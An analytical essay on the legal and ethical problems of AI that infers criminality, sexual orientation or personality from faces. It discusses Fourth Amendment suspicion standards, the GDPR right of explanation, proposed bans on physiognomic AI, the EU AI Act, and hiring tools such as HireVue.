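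Brennan-Marquez finds this standard in the Supreme Court's decisions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin patted down all the customers and found heroin on one man. The Court ruled the search unlawful because the officers knew nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez believes the result would have been the same if a study had shown that 51 per cent of the tavern's weekday afternoon customers had links to drugs. This is conjecture, but *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) reports that courts have consistently found statistical likelihoods estimated by humans too impersonal to justify a search.

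Requiring reasons serves purposes other than accuracy. A judge who hears the reasons can notice that suspicion rests on race, religion or political membership. The requirement also limits police discretion. If the Contraband Detector listed 1,000 addresses in New York, officers could choose among them, knowing that a judge would approve any they picked. The Fourth Amendment's framers wanted to prevent this kind of discretion, which British officials had under general warrants that did not specify whom or what to search. Pasquale fears that software scoring everyone's criminal threat would have much the same effect.

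This comparison applies even to a perfect classifier, which would never expose an innocent person to a search. Many adults have at some time driven too fast, bought drugs or cheated on their taxes. Software that correctly identified everyone who had ever broken a law would therefore flag a large part of the population and leave the police to decide whom to pursue.

### Dogs, radar guns and anonymous tips

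The police already rely on indicators they cannot fully explain. An officer doesn't need to know how a dog smells cocaine, and in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that the police don't have to satisfy a fixed checklist of evidence before relying on a trained dog. If a dog's alert can justify a search, it might seem that a reliable face classifier's output can too.

Brennan-Marquez answers that even a reliable dog's alert is only one fact among others. The officer sees the circumstances and can judge whether something other than drugs set the dog off. One court rejected an alert largely because the dog had been working in sweltering heat. An alert also points to a specific explanation, that this suitcase contains drugs, so the officer knows where to search. The Contraband Detector picks out a person without giving that guidance, and a face classified as criminal would reveal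 even less, because it would not show what the crime was, when it happened or where to find the evidence.

Brennan-Marquez's reply is weaker if the classifier is perfect, because much of it concerns how an officer can tell a correct alert from a mistaken one, and a perfect classifier makes no mistakes. The rest concerns the need to check for forbidden grounds and to restrain discretion. He concedes that most decisions about suspicion raise neither concern, and that automation might in theory suit those cases. He insists on explanations because nobody can be sure in advance which cases will raise these concerns.

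Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, accepts his reading of the Fourth Amendment but thinks he asks too much of machines. Engineers can test an opaque system by changing its inputs and observing the results. Selbst argues that an explanation is useful only if it answers a particular legal worry. If the worry is racial bias, a test for racial bias will address it. When the police act on an anonymous tip, courts want some sign that it is reliable, such as details that officers have confirmed, but they do not require a full account of how the informant got the information.

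The two scholars also disagree about *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). Federal agents stopped a man at Honolulu airport who had paid $2,100 in twenty-dollar bills for a 48-hour trip to Miami, under a name that did not match his telephone listing. He had checked no luggage and looked nervous. The Supreme Court upheld the stop. Brennan-Marquez thinks drug trafficking explained these facts, taken together, better than any innocent account could. Selbst thinks the Court added up facts that predict crime, as a machine would, and never asked why they predict it.

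Selbst's defence is more persuasive for a system that uses many facts about a situation than for one that uses only a face. He calls the Contraband Detector "a magical device" because its output seems not to depend on context. A realistic system would revise its estimate given new information, such as that the trip to Miami fell on Super Bowl weekend. A classifier restricted to facial structure could not do this. It would give a man the same score wherever he was and whatever he had done. Selbst also wants judges to stay involved, to supply facts the machine lacks and reject results that make no sense. It is hard to see how a judge could do either with a score based only on facial structure.

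The argument from reasons is Pasquale's best, but it has limits. It rests on one scholar's interpretation of American law, and others hold that all suspicion is ultimately statistical. It also applies most clearly when the face is the only ground for suspicion. Brennan-Marquez would let the police cite a prediction alongside other evidence if people can understand how the tool reached it.

### Persons, diamonds and patients

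Pasquale illustrates the duty to give reasons by contrasting persons with things, using the example of a program that finds diamonds in a mountain. Read literally, this contrast would count against much of medicine. For example, FaceAge, a neural network described in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, estimates a person's biological age from a photograph. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and their colleagues trained it on about 59,000 pictures of presumably healthy people and then applied it to more than 6,000 cancer patients. On average, the patients looked about five years older than they were, and those who looked older tended to die sooner.

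FaceAge classifies people by features they mostly cannot control, and nobody can fully trace how it reaches a given estimate, but its estimate is not an accusation. A doctor who uses it to choose a gentler treatment acts in the patient's interest, can compare the estimate with other tests, and can ask for consent. Pasquale's complaint about moral judgement fits this case better than his diamond example does, because it leaves room for medical uses.

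However, moral judgement can't be the only thing that entitles someone to an explanation. If an insurer used the same estimate to raise someone's premium, or a hospital used it to refuse an expensive operation, the person would surely deserve an explanation, even though nobody had judged them morally. The duty to give reasons seems to arise when an institution uses an inference against someone. It therefore limits how institutions use facial inference, but gives no reason to object to the inference itself.

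### Would an explanation be enough?

Pasquale's remedy is a right of explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation. His footnote leads to a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, who said the regulation would create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed this in 2017. They pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of individual decisions only in its preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles promise "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean a general description of how a system works. Whether the law created the right Pasquale wanted to protect was still disputed when his column appeared.

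The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator would have to weigh the competing interests.

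The ruling gives Pasquale much of what he hoped for in the private sector, where he placed the right. It helps less with his main concern, because a separate EU directive governs how the police handle personal data in criminal matters.

Such an explanation would not answer Pasquale's objections either. The police might tell a man, "The software flagged you because your upper lip is strongly curved. With a straighter lip, your score would have been below the threshold." This would tell him how the system used his data and how a different face would have changed the result. It might help him expose a measurement error. But it would give no reason to think that he has done anything wrong, and it would imply that he could avoid suspicion by altering his face. As Brennan-Marquez remarks, not every explanation is a justification. Pasquale makes his closing advice depend on the lack of a right of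 explanation, so he asks for less than his arguments require, which is a right not to become a suspect without a good reason.

### What carries over to sexual orientation

Most of this reasoning is about criminal law and does not transfer easily to the studies of sexual orientation. Being gay is not an offence in most countries, so there is no suspicion to justify or warrant to refuse. Where the law does punish gay people, the punishment would be just as unjust if the police could plausibly explain why they suspected someone. The column offers mainly internal critiques of these studies.

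Some of the objections to inferring criminality from faces also apply to inferring sexual orientation. Reflexivity applies because people who know that software is used to detect homosexuality may change how they present themselves, or stop declaring their orientation on the sites that supply the labels. The fear of social control is arguably more serious here than in the case of crime, because there is a long history of attempts to "cure" gay people, and a biological explanation of the link between face and orientation could encourage more. The argument about what people can control matters less, since it would be wrong to harm people for being gay even if they had chosen it.

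The most direct objection to a perfect classifier of sexual orientation is that it would expose people who want to keep their orientation private. Every gain in accuracy would expose more of them. Kosinski and Wang gave this danger as a reason to publish their results. Pasquale mentions privacy only in connection with the police, not sexual orientation.

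## Should this research be regulated, or not done at all?

Pasquale told machine-learning researchers to improve facial inference or shun it. Kosinski and Wang see warning the people at risk as a reason to do such research, even though its results frighten them. Others want lawmakers to ban the practice, or want publishers to stop printing the studies.

### Publishing as a warning

Kosinski and Wang write that they thought for a long time about whether to publish. They decided that companies and governments already had the photographs and, judging by several patents, already knew that face-recognition software could reveal intimate traits. They had used only off-the-shelf tools and standard methods, so they believed their paper gave such organisations no advantage. They also argue that gay people could not take precautions against a danger they had never heard of. As a precedent, they cite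 Kosinski's 2013 paper showing that Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits. They say Facebook stopped making Likes publicly visible within weeks.

The precedent doesn't carry over well to faces, because Facebook could hide everyone's Likes by changing a setting, but few people would agree to cover their faces. Kosinski and Wang concede this. They add that laws may restrain Facebook but not hackers or foreign intelligence services, and conclude that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on human rights and tolerance, not on privacy. This may be true, but it makes the warning less useful to those in most danger. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) reports that, as of 2024, 63 countries outlawed homosexuality and 11 of them punished it with death. A gay man in one of those countries learns from the study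 that his face may reveal that he is gay, but not how he could protect himself.

Andrews and colleagues also reply that a warning can serve as an advertisement. They write that firms have "predictably" tried to profit from what those firms take to be new capabilities. Their evidence for this is thin. They list Faception among the products that followed the recent wave of studies, but Faception was already selling its software in 2016, before Wang and Kosinski's paper appeared. Wang and Kosinski cite press coverage of the company to show that such tools already existed. Andrews and colleagues also say that authoritarian governments use such technologies against dissent, but they name no government that has used a classifier of sexual orientation.

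The objection is more persuasive if it concerns credibility. A police force that wanted to arrest gay men could use a worthless classifier if respected scientists had said that faces reveal sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang have lent face reading some of this credibility. In their author note, they write that the physiognomists' main claim, that the face displays character to some extent, "is supported by modern science". According to Andrews and colleagues, they also claimed "strong support" in the preprint for the theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation, then softened this to "consistent with" in the published version. They could have warned about privacy without making either claim, as their own argument about grooming shows.

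### Banning it in principle

In December 2018, three months after the column appeared, the AI Now Institute at New York University warned that physiognomic ideas were returning in software that supposedly reads emotions. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Luke Stark, a media scholar, and Jevan Hutson, a technology policy advocate with a law degree, turned such warnings into proposals for legislation. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank people's body composition, protected status (such as race or gender), perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes from their physical or behavioural characteristics.

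This covers voice, gait and heart rate as well as faces. Stark and Hutson argue that even a program that only finds a face in a picture makes a crude physiognomic judgement. They expect critics to say that they have lumped harmless technologies together with harmful ones. They accept the point, but reply that many common technologies do rest on physiognomic principles. Their argument may identify the problem correctly, but a law based on it would be awkward, because it would put a camera that focuses on faces in the same category as Faception.

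Their first proposal is that lawmakers reject physiognomic AI outright as oppressive and unjust. The other three would use existing branches of American law:

- Consumer protection law would declare it unfair and deceptive in itself. Otherwise regulators would have to fight every product separately, and sellers could keep arguing about the evidence.
- Biometric privacy laws would add it to their forbidden practices. The model is an Illinois statute that already bars companies from selling or profiting from people's biometric data.
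- Civil rights law would keep it out of places open to the public, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres.

A bill introduced in Washington State in 2020 combined several of these ideas but did not pass. It would have banned AI profiling of people's character or propensities in public places and in decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs.

Stark and Hutson have little faith in procedural safeguards such as consent or human review. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists with calipers working throughout public life, and a reform that gave each one a supervisor. Such a reform would imply that measuring skulls is sound in principle and only needs better management. They see the same defect in transparency, because it shifts the debate from whether to use such systems to how to use them.

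Pasquale relies on this kind of safeguard. He proposes a right of explanation, writing that people subjected to such moral judgements "deserve a chance to understand and contest them". Stark and Hutson's criticism therefore applies to his remedy, but much less to his objections of principle. Like him, they argue that better data would require far more surveillance. They cite his book *The Black Box Society* once, in a note on data collection, but not the column, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them.

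Stark and Hutson weaken their case by claiming that facial inference cannot work. They call reliable judgements of character from appearance "epistemologically impossible" and say the technologies predict no better than random number generators. But several published classifiers did beat chance, even if only by detecting grooming or the source of a photograph. A ban based on impossibility would be open to challenge if one well-controlled experiment succeeded. Their argument that facial inference is unjust avoids this problem, but they support it mainly with the history of phrenology and scientific racism. Pasquale's reasons for rejecting even an accurate classifier would have strengthened that argument.

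### Harm from bad science

Andrews and colleagues trace the harm to the faulty science. Machine learning involves theory, even though researchers often present it as theory-free, because somebody has to choose the photographs, define the labels and decide what counts as a successful classification. Anyone who then acts on the output is treating it as a fact about cause and effect. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a medical program trained on doctors' past diagnoses. Doctors have often mistaken the typical female symptoms of a heart attack for anxiety, so when a woman arrives with those symptoms, the program makes a dangerous decision based on a wrong theory of their cause and sends her home with a sedative.

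Andrews and colleagues quote the Greek physician Galen, who objected in the second century that physiognomists recorded which features went with which characters but left the cause "untold". Pasquale makes a similar complaint about mere correlation.

Andrews and colleagues also question the 2024 laboratory study of political orientation, which is better controlled than the others. The algorithm relied mostly on the jawline, the nostrils, the outer lips and the angle of the eyebrows, the parts of a face whose proportions change most when the head tips forward. The liberals' average face had a smaller chin and a lower nose and mouth, as it would if they had tipped their heads slightly further forward than the conservatives. The researchers had told participants to keep the chin at a right angle to the body, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that students can do this precisely and recommend a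 bite bar, which holds the jaw still. They inferred the tilt from averaged pictures and did not test it, but it is a plausible confound that the laboratory conditions did not fully rule out.

Their remedies are milder than Stark and Hutson's. They want stricter research standards, reviewers who know the subject, and more awareness of the history of physiognomy. They argue that machine learning is especially vulnerable because a few hours of programming can produce a publishable result, and conference reviewers often know little about the psychology or biology involved. They also want researchers to consider how companies might exploit a result before deciding whether to pursue or publicise it.

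Andrews and colleagues tie harm so closely to error that they say little about accurate classifiers. If wrong theories cause the harm, better theories should reduce it, but a better classifier of sexual orientation would endanger more people. Pasquale addresses accurate systems directly in his objections of principle. Andrews and colleagues cite Stark and Hutson but not Pasquale.

### What the publishers did

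In May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could tell from a photograph whether someone was a criminal. In its press release, which Stark and Hutson quote, the university promised "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias", and said the software would help the police prevent crime. It expected the research to appear in a book series from Springer, a large academic publisher.

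On 23 June the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of natural scientists, social scientists and technicians, published an open letter to Springer. VentureBeat reported that more than 1,000 people had signed it. The letter asked Springer to withdraw the paper *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing* and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. The coalition argued that such statistics reflect the harsher treatment of people of colour. Pasquale had treated the unrepresentativeness of prisoners as an internal critique, but the coalition saw the same problem as a reason to stop the research, because it thought no data from the criminal justice system could ever be suitable for predicting criminality.

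Springer did not publish the paper, but the letter may not have influenced that decision. The publisher said it had never accepted the paper and that, after peer review, the series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, a week before the letter appeared.

The journal that published Hashemi and Hall's criminality study retracted it in the same year. The stated reason was that the researchers had not sought approval from an ethics committee before using people's biometric data. The retraction notice does not mention the mismatched collections of photographs.

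Both decisions therefore rested on ordinary academic procedure, and neither created a rule against facial inference. An ethics committee would not necessarily stop such work either, since Stanford's review board approved Kosinski and Wang's study. Journals can also be slow to resolve criticisms. In 2020 *Nature Communications* published a study that used software to track changes in trustworthiness through faces in historical paintings. The editors added a note about criticisms eight days later, but The Debrief's *No, Machine Learning Can't Predict Trustworthiness Based on Faces* reported that they were still reviewing the study almost two years afterwards.

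### What the law forbids

The European Union has since banned some uses of facial inference under its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(d) forbids selling or using an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. According to the preamble, people should be judged on "their actual behaviour". This is close to the standard of suspicion that Pasquale took from Brennan-Marquez, and the ban applies however accurate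 the software is, so it addresses his main concern better than a right of explanation would.

The wording leaves gaps. A police force that combined the score with other information could argue that it had not relied "solely" on a face. The article also refers to the risk of "committing" an offence, which fits a prediction better than a claim to recognise people who have already offended. The Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which might include a search for terrorists.

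Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of software that guesses social media users' political orientation from their photographs and sends them targeted messages. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that a dataset includes enough people from each ethnic group, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The law enforcement exception sounds alarmingly broad, although the preamble mentions only sorting images by features such as hair or eye colour.

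Neither article would stop the studies that Pasquale criticised. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market. Data protection law would still restrict how researchers collected the faces and labels. The Act does not address his wider suggestion that some research programmes are best not pursued.

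Personality and intelligence are also missing from the list in Article 5(1)(g). A company could lawfully sell a detector of good poker players, but could not sell ordinary police forces a detector of future paedophiles that relied on faces alone. The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk", which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties have not yet taken effect, and they are the kind of safeguard that Stark and Hutson distrust. The Act is stricter about emotions, and bans software that infers them from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

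American law varies by state. The Illinois biometric statute requires companies to get written consent before scanning the geometry of someone's face, and lets people sue companies that don't. It does not apply to state or local government agencies, including the police. Since January 2026, Illinois has also forbidden employers to use AI in hiring if this results in discrimination against a legally protected group. Neither rule bans employers from inferring an applicant's character from a photograph, and an applicant who needs the job may feel unable to refuse consent.

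### Personality scores from LinkedIn photographs

Employers have already used facial analysis on a large scale. HireVue, an American company, sold video interviews in which software assessed candidates' faces and voices. In 2019 a rights group complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's practices were unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 the company announced that it would stop analysing faces, but it continued to analyse intonation and behaviour.

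A group of economists has since revived the idea with still photographs. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores predicted business school rank, pay, job changes and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. The personality scores were only weakly related to test scores, so the photographs contained information about careers that the tests had missed.

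It is less clear that this information was about personality. Kachur and colleagues trained the network for a 2020 study, using 31,367 photographs of 12,447 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. The correlation between predicted and self-reported scores averaged 0.24, so the predictions accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the volunteers' answers. Andrews and colleagues object that Kachur and colleagues treated this success as evidence of a biological link without ruling out other explanations. One such explanation could be the way people choose their pictures, since the volunteers had uploaded their own and LinkedIn users choose theirs too.

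A score that measures personality so weakly could predict pay for other reasons. It might reflect health, family wealth or how much the person paid the photographer. Employers may also prefer certain faces. The score would then predict pay even if it revealed nothing about character, and a company that used it to select applicants would automate that preference. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the economists considered such social mechanisms, including how others perceive a person, as well as genes and hormones.

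The economics blog Marginal Revolution was "impressed" by the study, while Gizmodo called it "AI phrenology". The economists themselves seem to have become more cautious about using the measure in hiring. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution quoted in February 2025, they called it suitable for wide adoption in both hiring and academic research, partly because it might be harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, though they mentioned ethical concerns. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they no longer recommend it for hiring and warn that its growing use in screening threatens individual autonomy and may lead to statistical discrimination. The earlier claim about manipulation was doubtful in any case because of the reflexivity that Pasquale described, since applicants who knew that an employer scored their photographs would soon learn to choose better ones.

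Consumers can also buy a reading of their own faces. A writer at McGill University tried an app that measures a photograph and returns a long report on the user's character. According to his report, he was a "watchful, steady guardian", his broad jaw meant he commits long term, and he resembled Dwight Eisenhower, Ernest Hemingway and Adele. The AI Act's bans would probably not apply to such an app, because it doesn't predict crime or infer any of the traits on the EU's list.
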